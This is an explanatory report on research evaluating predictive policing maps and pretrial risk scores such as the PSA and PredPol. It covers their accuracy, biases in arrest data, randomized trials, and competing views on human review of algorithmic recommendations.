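# What evaluations of algorithms in policing and courts teach about overseeing high-stakes AI

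## What the tools predict and how their effects are tested

Predictive policing means using a statistical model to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, and then basing police action on the forecast. Courts use closely related models to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Police departments and courts, mostly in the United States, have used these tools for more than a decade. Few of the tools are sophisticated by the standards of current AI. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods such as regression. But researchers have tested some of the tools inside institutions that can stop, arrest and detain people, with a human official making the final decision. The results are therefore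 some of the best available evidence on what human oversight of a high-stakes algorithm does in practice.

### Maps, lists and scores

A crime map marks small areas for extra patrol. PredPol, a commercial program that a number of US police departments used in the 2010s, divided a city into 500-foot squares and highlighted those where its model predicted the highest risk of crimes such as burglary. Officers then spent spare patrol time in those squares. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that crime is not randomly distributed, which is a reasonable starting point for this approach.

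A heat list is a ranked list of people whom a model or points system marks as likely to shoot someone, be shot or commit a crime. The Chicago Police Department kept one called the Strategic Subject List in the 2010s. Police can use such a list in very different ways, from offering the people on it social services to watching them more closely.

A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to miss court, be rearrested or reoffend. The main example below is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US pretrial score calculated from a person's age and eight criminal history factors. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with counties as large as Los Angeles.

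The whole PSA formula is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs. Each input can add points to one or more of three totals, which cover failure to appear in court, new criminal arrest, and new violent criminal arrest. A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk, and the third into a yes-or-no flag.

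Take a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting who already has a case pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year:

| Fact about the person | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current offense not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
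| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Nothing else on record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Reported result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

At 23, the same person with the same record would have two fewer points and drop from 5 to 4 on the new-arrest scale. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error, and from combining the three results into one number.

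The scores come without a recommendation, so each jurisdiction writes its own framework, usually a grid, to match pairs of scores with conditions of release. In Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), a 4 for appearance and a 5 for arrest lead to Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework* (2018) put the same scores at the third of five levels of conditional release, one above a level that already called for two phone contacts a month where available. So people with identical scores can face different supervision because officials in their states made different policy choices.

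Local rules also have to account for what the points leave out. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge and scores very low. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff check after scoring whether any charge is murder or carries life imprisonment, either of which creates a presumption of detention. Montana instead lets judges depart from the grid when, for example, the charges are serious or violent.

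### From records to outcomes

All of these tools are meant to work through a chain of steps. Officials record past events, a model turns the records into a score, and a local rule turns the score into a recommendation. A judge or officer then makes a decision, someone carries it out, and an outcome follows. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that developers benchmark most such systems on predictive accuracy and neglect the later steps, which helps explain why accurate models sometimes fail to help the people they affect.

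Any step in this process can fail, starting with the records. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a trial in four Utah counties that the state's software could not read criminal records from some other states, so it produced no PSA for arrestees who had them. The same score can also correspond to a different success rate in a new place. A score of 1 went with a success rate of roughly 90% where researchers developed the PSA, but a county adopting the tool does not know its own rates until it has collected data.

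A recommendation depends on a choice about how much risk justifies how much restriction, and the model cannot make that choice. In Montana, 46% of people with the highest new-arrest score, a 6, were not arrested. A grid that treated everyone with a 6 as a future offender would be wrong about nearly half of them.

Many institutions require human review, meaning that a person must check an algorithm's output and be free to reject it before it takes effect. An override is a decision by a judge or officer that departs from the tool's recommendation. Overrides can be very common. In the Utah trial, in 46.1% of the cases where judges had the PSA, it recommended release without cash bail and the judge set cash bail anyway. That figure alone is a poor measure of the tool's influence, because judges who never saw the PSA set bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of their cases. Seeing the PSA may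 therefore have moved some judges toward its recommendation.

A recommendation may not have its intended result even when the judge follows it. Imai and colleagues point out that a defendant who owes no cash bail can stay in jail because of another case, an immigration hold or a psychiatric evaluation. Similarly, a crime map cannot affect crime in squares that patrol cars do not reach. Evaluators use the term "implementation fidelity" for how closely staff followed the program's plan.

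A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not whether intervening would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those who would avoid rearrest under either decision, those whom cash bail would keep from rearrest, those whom it would lead to rearrest, and those who would be rearrested regardless. Two defendants with the same high score can belong to different groups. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites studies in which court reminders improved appearance rates by about 30 to 50%, while adequate research has not shown that requiring money up front improves them. A judge who correctly identifies someone likely to miss court and responds with cash bail may therefore be choosing a measure that does not work.

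### Three questions about a tool

"Does it work?" can therefore mean several things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that arguments about these tools often run together:

- **Predictive validity:** how well does the tool predict the outcome it is meant to predict?
- **AI versus human:** does it predict better than a judge or officer working without it?
- **AI plus human:** what happens to decisions and outcomes when officials use the tool?

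Comparing an algorithm's predictions with a judge's is complicated because the two use different information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the algorithm's prediction is f(X), a function of recorded characteristics such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts missing from the data and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. The judge can predict better or worse than the algorithm, depending on whether the useful information in U outweighs the noise and the judge's own inconsistency.

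A tool can predict well but no better than judges, or predict better than judges but change nothing because judges ignore it. The review describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) of bail decisions under New York-style rules, which let judges consider only a narrow set of risks. It suggested that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%. The first randomized trial of giving judges a risk score, also covered in the review, found no detectable effect. The two studies used different algorithms in different places, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows how far a simulated gain can be from a measured one.

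### How well the tools predict

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure of a tool when the outcome is rare. In the Wisconsin trial described below, about 6% of arrestees had a new violent offense recorded. A tool that predicted no violence for anyone would have been right about 94% of the time but useless for identifying that 6%.

Most studies instead report the area under the curve, or AUC. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. At 0.70, the tool puts about three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order.

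For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, drawing on an earlier systematic review of six instruments. For sentencing tools, they report AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The narrower range deserves more weight because Fazel and colleagues found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, tended to overstate performance.

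Reviewers disagree about whether these numbers are good. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) describes its findings as typically "good to excellent". Fazel and colleagues describe the sentencing tools as poor to moderate, although the two reviews' AUC ranges overlap heavily. Part of the difference comes from the standards they used. Fazel and colleagues declined to use the usual AUC categories, arguing that researchers apply them inconsistently and that the right standard depends on how a court uses the tool.

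AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level. Detecting that error requires checking calibration, which means comparing predicted rates with observed ones. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

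### What the outcome data miss

All of these figures depend on the outcome that researchers can observe. Courts care about pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime while awaiting trial. Arrests measure crime imperfectly, because many crimes go unreported or unsolved, and the chance that an offense leads to arrest depends on where police are looking.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows how a model trained on arrest data can mispredict crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes neighborhood will correctly predict that this person is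 more likely to be rearrested, but the prediction will be wrong as a forecast of crime. Adding neighborhood data therefore improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of behavior. If police then patrol according to such predictions, the resulting arrests can shape later predictions, creating a feedback loop.

Some researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as a nearly unbiased measure, because police have less discretion over them than over arrests for drug or traffic offenses. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) casts doubt on this, finding that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the offender's race, among other things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear. That seems right, though even this measure involves an official's choice, since the PSA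 counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

Outcomes are also hidden when a judge keeps someone in jail, because nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. This is called the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions. Detained people might not have behaved like released people with the same score, because judges may have detained them for reasons that aren't in the data. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges.

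### How researchers test effects

An impact evaluation measures what changed because an institution used a tool, not how accurately the tool predicts. The most reliable design is usually a randomized trial, in which chance determines which cases or areas get the tool. The groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which court staff gave the judge the PSA scores and recommendation if the last digit of the case number was even, and the judge decided without them if it was odd.

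When researchers can't randomize, they look for a quasi-experiment, a situation in which circumstances have created two comparable groups. One county may adopt a risk score before a similar neighbor does, or a cutoff may cause nearly identical people to be treated differently. But other things can change at the same time and affect the results. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the effect of risk scores on jail populations from that of the wider movement for prosecutorial reform.

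A study also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Power grows with the number of cases and is lower when the outcome is rare. In the Dane County analysis of 1,891 cases, 29.7% of arrestees missed court with the PSA and 29.3% without it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from a decrease of about 3.6 percentage points to an increase of about 4.6. There were only 60 new violent offenses with the PSA and 49 without it, too few to distinguish a modest benefit from a substantial harm.

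Imai and colleagues reported little overall impact on decisions or outcomes. This is a null result, meaning that the study found no statistically detectable effect, which may mean there was none or that there was too little data to see one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably powered and take its result to imply that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The data make a large effect on missed court dates unlikely, but are consistent with a small one that a busy court might still value. They rule out very little about the effect on violence, the outcome that worries the public most.

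## Four views of what the evidence teaches

People who know these studies well still disagree about what to do with the tools. Some want judges and officers to have less freedom to depart from a prediction, while others want a person to keep the decision. A third group doubts that a prediction changes much either way, and a fourth wants police and courts to stop using the tools. Evaluations can test the factual claims behind each position but not the value judgments.

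### Algorithms predict better, so officials should have less discretion

The case for narrowing discretion starts with how officials perform without a tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also worked with Jon Kleinberg on the New York bail simulation, review the evidence on judges in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between these predictions and the defendants' records 20 years later was only about 0.2.

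Judges also differ from one another. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Even a single judge can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the case. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss. In one study that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite, racial discrimination appeared to explain around two-thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants' release rates.

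This is strong evidence that judges are inconsistent but weaker evidence that they predict badly, since judges who agree about a defendant's risk can still disagree about how much risk justifies jail.

The next premise is that algorithms predict better than people. Dressel and Farid had earlier cast doubt on this by finding that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn right away whether each prediction was correct. This is closer to the situation of judges, who may find out months later or never. But the participants were not judges with a defendant in front of them, so the experiment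 does not show how much courtroom information would have helped.

Finally, supporters argue that, in Ludwig and Mullainathan's words, "it is easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers." Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that many tools have disappointed, some were no more accurate than judges, and some did harm. They blame poor construction. Developers train tools on incomplete data, choose outcomes that don't match what judges are trying to achieve, and neglect how judges will respond to the output. But they argue that developers can find and correct these mistakes.

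Supporters differ on how readily to adopt risk tools. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician who has built forecasting models for parole and domestic violence cases, judges a tool against current practice rather than perfection. That standard is easier to meet, because his own research found that parole boards made substantial prediction errors. Dobbie and Yang (2019), in *Proposals for Improving the U.S. Pretrial System*, are more cautious. They considered the evidence for risk tools strong enough for pilot tests, with wide adoption only if those succeeded. They were ready to recommend immediate nationwide use of court-date reminders and default release for low-risk defendants.

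If this view is right, courts that follow a well-built score should be able to detain fewer people without more pretrial misconduct, and overriding the score should generally make results worse. Null results should appear mainly where the tool was poor or officials ignored it. But supporters can blame almost any failure on how the tool was built, so a fair test requires them to say before the evaluation starts that the tool is good enough.

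### Officials have facts the tool lacks, and must answer for the decision

The case for keeping a human decision combines an argument about information with one about responsibility. The information argument is that people may know relevant facts that a formula can't take into account. The PSA, for example, adds points for a missed court date. If a defendant missed it because of emergency surgery, a defense lawyer can tell the judge, but the formula has no place to enter the reason. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of the same problem in the 1950s. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

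Meehl generally preferred formulas, and he and his colleagues later warned that experts left to themselves find too many exceptions of this kind. So broken-leg cases don't show that overrides help on average, which depends on how often officials spot a real exception and how often they mistakenly think they have.

Judges also have to do more than predict. Dobbie and Yang cite American Bar Association standards under which judges should balance individual liberty, appearance in court and public safety. At sentencing, judges may also consider remorse and what punishment the crime deserves. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that the outcomes in the data are often poor measures of these goals. A judge who releases someone with a high risk score may therefore have predicted the risk accurately but decided that detention would be unjust.

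The responsibility argument would apply even to a very accurate tool. Pretrial detention jails a person whom the law presumes innocent. On this view, someone with legal authority should hear that person's objections, give reasons and face an appeal. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. Legislators in several places have also required human review.

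If the information argument is right, officials who use a tool should do better than the tool alone, especially when they have learned something the records omit. If most overrides turn out to be mistakes, this argument fails but the responsibility argument doesn't, because a legislature could reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in return for having a person who must justify each detention. But it gets that benefit only if the person exercises judgment rather than approving every recommendation without considering it.

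### The institution determines the effect

Another possibility is that information alone rarely changes what institutions do or what happens to the people in them. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson (2023) argues more broadly in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* that most criminal justice interventions tested in randomized trials have little lasting effect, and that the few that succeed usually fail when tried elsewhere.

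Her main evidence is a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. They gathered 122 randomized trials from the previous fifty years, each with at least 100 participants and a measure of offending. The programs included counseling, job training, boot camps, intensive probation and extra policing of high-crime places. Only 29 trials (24%) found a statistically significant effect in the desired direction. The estimated effect was in the desired direction in 77 trials (63%), including those 29.

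Stevenson acknowledges that some of these trials were too small to be informative individually. But she argues that the total still matters, because if the programs worked and each trial had even a 40% chance of detecting it, at least 40% of the trials should have succeeded. This rules out that nearly all of the programs worked, but many still could have. If some programs had a useful effect and the rest had none, 29 successes would imply that about 57% of the programs worked, given a 40% chance of detection, or about 27%, given the conventional target of 80%. The lower figure fits the other count better, because it would put about 64% of all estimates in the desired direction, compared with 76% for the higher one. So a rough reading is that one program in four worked, or fewer if researchers left failed trials unpublished.

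The record of replication is worse. In a Minneapolis experiment in the early 1980s, domestic violence suspects whom police arrested had fewer repeat incidents over the next six months than those they only advised or separated from their accusers. Many states and cities then adopted mandatory arrest, but only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. Hawaii's Project HOPE gave people on probation a short, certain jail stay for each violation. It greatly reduced drug use and time behind bars in its first trial, and at least 160 places copied it. Trials at five sites then found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation.

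Stevenson explains the pattern by arguing that "stabilizers" are common and "cascades" are rare. Stabilizers are forces that push people back toward the path they were already on. For example, a participant may finish a job program and face the same employers and lack of opportunity as before. Cascades are chains of events in which a small change leads to larger ones, such as a job that leads to housing, which then helps someone stay off drugs. She argues against what she calls the engineer's view, the belief that researchers can use trials to map social causes and then adjust those causes to get reliable results.

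None of the program types she lists is a risk score, so applying her argument to algorithms is an extension, though a plausible one. Giving a judge a score is a small change to a system that otherwise stays the same, and it affects crime only through the actions of several other people, who can also offset it. For example, Ludwig and Mullainathan note that sentencing guidelines, which were meant to make judges more consistent, may simply have moved discretion to the prosecutors who choose the charges.

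But Stevenson excludes direct, almost mechanical effects from her claim. A rule that requires release for certain charges would immediately reduce the number of people in jail, whatever its effect on later crime. Her argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a score will reduce crime than to doubt that a binding rule will reduce detention. If the institutional view is right, evaluations should find small effects that fade and vary from place to place, with larger effects where officials also changed the rules, the default or the resources.

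### The replies to Stevenson

The online magazine Vital City and the Niskanen Center's journal *Hypertext* asked more than a dozen scholars, officials and others to respond to Megan Stevenson. Vital City's *Editors' Note* reports that they reached no broad consensus on how to read the research. Several accepted her main finding. Social Science Space's *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don't Work* quotes her clarification that she is claiming only that little works among the limited interventions researchers can randomize, not that "nothing works ever."

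Much of the argument was about what should count as success. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) quotes Sherry Glied's comparison with medicine, where fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics study in preclinical trials reach the market. Nobody concludes from this that drug research is futile. The criminologist Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, asks why a 5% or 10% improvement should count as failure. He also says that Stevenson downplays successes such as hot-spot policing, which sends officers to small high-crime areas. Stevenson does report that it slightly reduces crime in those areas, so the two disagree more about the value of small gains than about whether they exist. Because risk scores cost little per case, a gain from using them could be worth having even if it is too small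 for most trials to detect.

Another dispute was about which studies to count. Stevenson left out quasi-experiments because she thinks researchers have more freedom to adjust them until they yield a publishable result. Anna Harvey, in Vital City's *What Is ‘Gold Standard’ Evidence, Anyway?*, objects that randomized trials make up a small part of the evidence. Of 68 criminal justice articles that 21 economics journals accepted in 2023, only 10% reported a trial. She points to quasi-experiments which suggest, among other things, that courts can use less cash bail without more reoffending. She also answers that, among studies in the same field and journal, two common quasi-experimental designs show no more sign of such adjustment than trials do. That is a good reason to take well-designed quasi-experiments seriously. But Harvey calls her own list unsystematic, and a selection of successes can't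 show how often reforms fail.

Vital City's *Causal Research* disputes what the failed replications mean. Each trial compares the program with what local police or courts were already doing, so the same program can have a different effect at a new site. Researchers also learned something useful from the seven domestic violence trials, and two of them used the results to recommend repealing mandatory arrest laws. These points make the trials look more worthwhile, but they also support Stevenson's claim that success in one place is a poor guide to success in another.

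The director of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, blamed implementation. Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* proposes that the less deliberately staff carry out a program, the more likely it is to have no net effect. A prison work program can't help people who miss their shifts because of lockdowns, and if a trial doesn't record the lockdowns, evaluators may wrongly blame the idea behind the program. This is a strong argument for measuring how faithfully staff carry out a program, but it is weaker as a rebuttal, because agencies usually have to run the programs they adopt with ordinary staff and budgets. If a program works only when run with unusual care, the institution does determine its effect.

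Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, asks how many interventions would have to succeed for the engineer's view to be true. Stevenson gives no number. Someone who expects one reform in ten to work could accept all of her evidence and still run trials to find that one. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig draw roughly this lesson in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*. In Chicago, they write, a counseling program for teenagers cut violent-crime arrests, but the effect faded. The city then added mentors, and in a trial of the new version violent-crime arrests were 39% lower after 24 months. Stevenson suggests that people who want large changes must pursue systemic reform. Cook and Ludwig warn against this because nobody can test such a reform on a small scale first.

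These replies weaken Stevenson's claim that limited reforms are a dead end much more than they weaken the expectation that any particular reform will have little or no effect. That expectation is the more useful part of Stevenson's argument for someone deciding whether to buy a risk tool.

### The records are biased, so police and courts should stop using the tools

Abolitionists begin with the data. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. They call records shaped by such practices "dirty data", including records that officers deliberately falsified. They found that these records had gone directly into Chicago's predictive system and that there was a very high risk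 of the same thing in New Orleans. In Maricopa County, Arizona, secrecy kept the public from finding out whether it had happened. The case studies show that bad records can reach a model, but they don't measure how much those records changed its predictions or what police then did to anyone.

The next premise is that a feedback loop sends police back to the same people and places, as a simulation using Oakland drug-crime records illustrates. Amnesty International UK made a similar case in *Automated Racism* (2025), which reported that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive tools. It called for a ban, arguing that the tools lead to racial profiling and undermine the presumption of innocence.

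Abolitionists also reject the idea that better data or closer oversight would solve the problem. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, campaigned to dismantle predictive policing in Los Angeles instead of auditing it. The group regards the programs as a continuation of older ways of watching and displacing poor, Black and Latino residents. On this view, a more accurate model would only direct the same coercion more efficiently. Some critics extend the argument to courts. Stevenson cites the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who argues that pretrial algorithms reproduce inequities partly because developers take all their data from criminal justice agencies and none from the communities those agencies police.

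The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US nonprofit, spent years promoting risk assessment tools as a fairer alternative to cash bail, which can keep people in jail simply because they are poor. In February 2020 it reversed its position and announced that the tools could no longer be part of its solution. It argued that they rely on data that reflect structural racism and that using such data deepens the inequality. It urged courts and legislators to expand pretrial release without the tools. The reversal shows that people committed to bail reform can come to see the tools as an obstacle. The institute based its decision on the data behind the tools and not on a new impact evaluation, so the reversal is not evidence about how they affected detention rates.

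The best objection to abolition is that judges and officers can be biased too. If a court drops its risk score and changes nothing else, the same judge decides without it. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a well-built algorithm could reduce racial disparities in such a court. Abolitionists usually want courts to detain far fewer people as well. Dobbie and Yang's review supports part of that program, concluding that detention does great harm, including lost work and more crime later, and has relatively small benefits. But unless courts release everyone, someone still has to choose whom to hold, and abolitionists need to explain why that choice would be fairer without a score.

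If the empirical part of the abolitionist case is right, evaluations should find more stops or detention among groups that police already target, with little gain in safety. A tool that reduced both detention and racial disparities would be hard to reconcile with that prediction. Some people object to punishing or watching someone because of a forecast, and evidence of less crime would not address their objection.

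### Where the views part

The positions lead to different expectations on five questions. Some entries below are inferences from a view's premises, not statements by its supporters.

| Question | Narrow discretion | Keep a human decision | Institutions determine the effect | Stop using the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes improve? | Yes, if officials follow a good tool | Yes, if officials treat it as one source of information | Slightly, and not everywhere | Little safety gained, more coercion |
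| Do police data feed back? | Sometimes, but better design can correct it | Sometimes, but officials can notice it | It depends on what police do with forecasts | Yes, because of how police create the records |
| Do overrides help? | Usually not | Yes, in unusual cases | It depends on local habits and incentives | They leave the coercion in place |
| Is human review valuable? | Only if it corrects more errors than it adds | Yes, even at some cost in accuracy | Only with time, authority and support | It can make a harmful tool look legitimate |
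| Do the lessons apply to newer AI? | Partly, since better models should help more | Yes, and review may be harder | Yes, since the institutions are the same | Yes, with wider surveillance |

A null result on crime or missed court dates is consistent with several of these views, so interpreting it requires knowing whether the tool changed officials' decisions. If it didn't, the result provides little evidence about whether the tool's advice was good. If officials followed the advice and outcomes still didn't change, the result does more to weaken the case for narrowing their discretion.

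Cases where an official overrides the tool allow a more direct comparison of the two, but selective labels make that comparison difficult. Feedback is also hard to test, because researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers patrol, such as a survey of victims.

Newer AI could change the relative strength of these views as well as the size of the effects. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that machine learning can use speech, text and video, which older scores could not. A system given the defense lawyer's filing might account for the emergency surgery, which would remove one reason for a judge to override it. But a judge can check the PSA's nine inputs against a defendant's record in minutes, and could not check a large model's reasoning that way.

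## Whether predictive crime maps reduce crime

The most direct evidence on whether algorithms improve outcomes comes from predictive crime maps, which researchers have tested in field trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia. Even if a model can pick out where crime is about to happen and officers who go there prevent some of it, a police department gains nothing from the software unless it works better than what the department can already do, which is to map past crime and send extra patrols to the worst places. Only the Los Angeles researchers reported a statistically significant reduction in crime, and they did not get that figure by comparing the groups they had randomized.

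### How a forecast is supposed to prevent crime

PredPol's developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. A burglary, like an earthquake, seems to make another one nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because offenders return to places where they have succeeded. Statisticians call this kind of process self-exciting. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided each police area into boxes 150 meters on a side and gave each box an expected rate of crime at time t:

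λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, which depends on how much crime it had over the past year. The sum adds extra risk for each earlier crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each crime leads on average to θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose, using made-up values, that a box has a background rate of one burglary every 100 days (μ = 0.01 per day), each burglary leads on average to 0.2 more, and ω is 0.1 per day. One day after a burglary, the box's rate has risen by 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly triples it to 0.028. A month later, almost all of the increase has gone. But a box with a background rate of 12 burglaries a year has a daily rate of 0.033 even without a recent burglary, so it still ranks higher. The forecast therefore combines long-term hot spots with recent events. If the aftershock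 effect is small, the forecast will look much like an ordinary map of last year's crime.

The software has to estimate these values from records that don't show which crimes followed from earlier ones. It starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each crime was an aftershock, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the values stop changing much. Officers visit the highest-ranked boxes in their spare patrol time, and an offender who sees them there may put off a crime for a few hours or abandon it.

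There is already good evidence that policing crime hot spots reduces crime, even without forecasting. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, cite a review in which noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder were reported for 80% of police interventions at hot spots. A meta-analysis, *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime* (2024), concludes that patrols do more good the more closely police can target them at specific places and times. Forecast-led patrols could therefore easily reduce crime more than no extra patrols, even if the forecast were no better than a simple map of past crimes. To find out what the forecast adds, a study must compare two groups with the same amount of patrol but different maps.

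### Better maps in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues came close to this design. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, between November 2011 and January 2013, a crime analyst and the model each drew a map every day, usually with 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift. A random number then decided which map officers received. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew which kind they had, so enthusiasm for the new technology could not have affected the result. The trial covered 510 days. (The random assignment also makes it possible to compare the racial make-up of arrests under the two maps, which is a separate question from whether crime fell.)

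The researchers compared accuracy by counting crimes in the boxes on maps that officers had not received, so that patrols could not affect the count. They did this in one Los Angeles division and two police divisions in Kent, England. In Kent, they tested only accuracy.

| Division | Share of crimes in the model's boxes | Share of crimes in the analyst's boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
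| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The model was more accurate in all three places, although it still missed more than 90% of crimes. It also saved work, since the analysts spent an hour and a half to four hours a day on their maps.

It is less clear that aftershocks explain the model's advantage. The Los Angeles analysts concentrated on small clusters of crimes from the past week. Only 27% of the Southwest analyst's boxes reappeared on the next day's map, compared with 97% of the model's, and 62% of the model's were still there after a month. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the boxes analysts chose had no crime during the experiment. The analysts did about as well as a simple ranking of boxes by their last seven days of crime. The model may therefore have done better mainly because it gave more weight to places with a long record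 of crime, which a department could also do by counting a full year of reports. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a related model outperformed long-term maps of homicide, but in these trials they compared their model only with analysts and with maps of the past three or seven days.

The paper reports that patrols using the model's maps reduced crime by 7.4% compared with an estimate of what would have happened with no patrols in the boxes. This figure doesn't show how much crime fell compared with patrols using the analysts' maps.

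The researchers got this figure by relating each day's crime to the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the model's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). On days with the analyst's map, it was associated with 0.47 fewer (standard error 0.51), so patrols using that map had no statistically detectable effect. But the difference between the two estimates is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the data don't show that patrols worked better with the model's map.

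The patrol minutes are also hard to interpret, because only the maps were assigned at random. Officers went to the boxes in the time left over between calls. A day with more crime usually brings more calls and leaves less spare time, so crime would tend to be lower on days with more patrol minutes even if the patrols deterred nobody.

A simpler test compares crime on the days when officers had the model's map with crime on the days when they had the analyst's. In a rough comparison using the published counts, there were 1,938 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the 249 days with the model's map, and 2,065 on the 261 days with the analyst's. Adjusted for the mix of divisions, crime was about 1% lower with the model, with a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points either way. The paper's own estimates imply a gap of about 4 points, so the counts are consistent with both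 the reported benefit and no benefit. If a patrol on one day deterred crime on the next, the comparison would understate the difference, though the researchers cite evidence that such effects last only about two hours.

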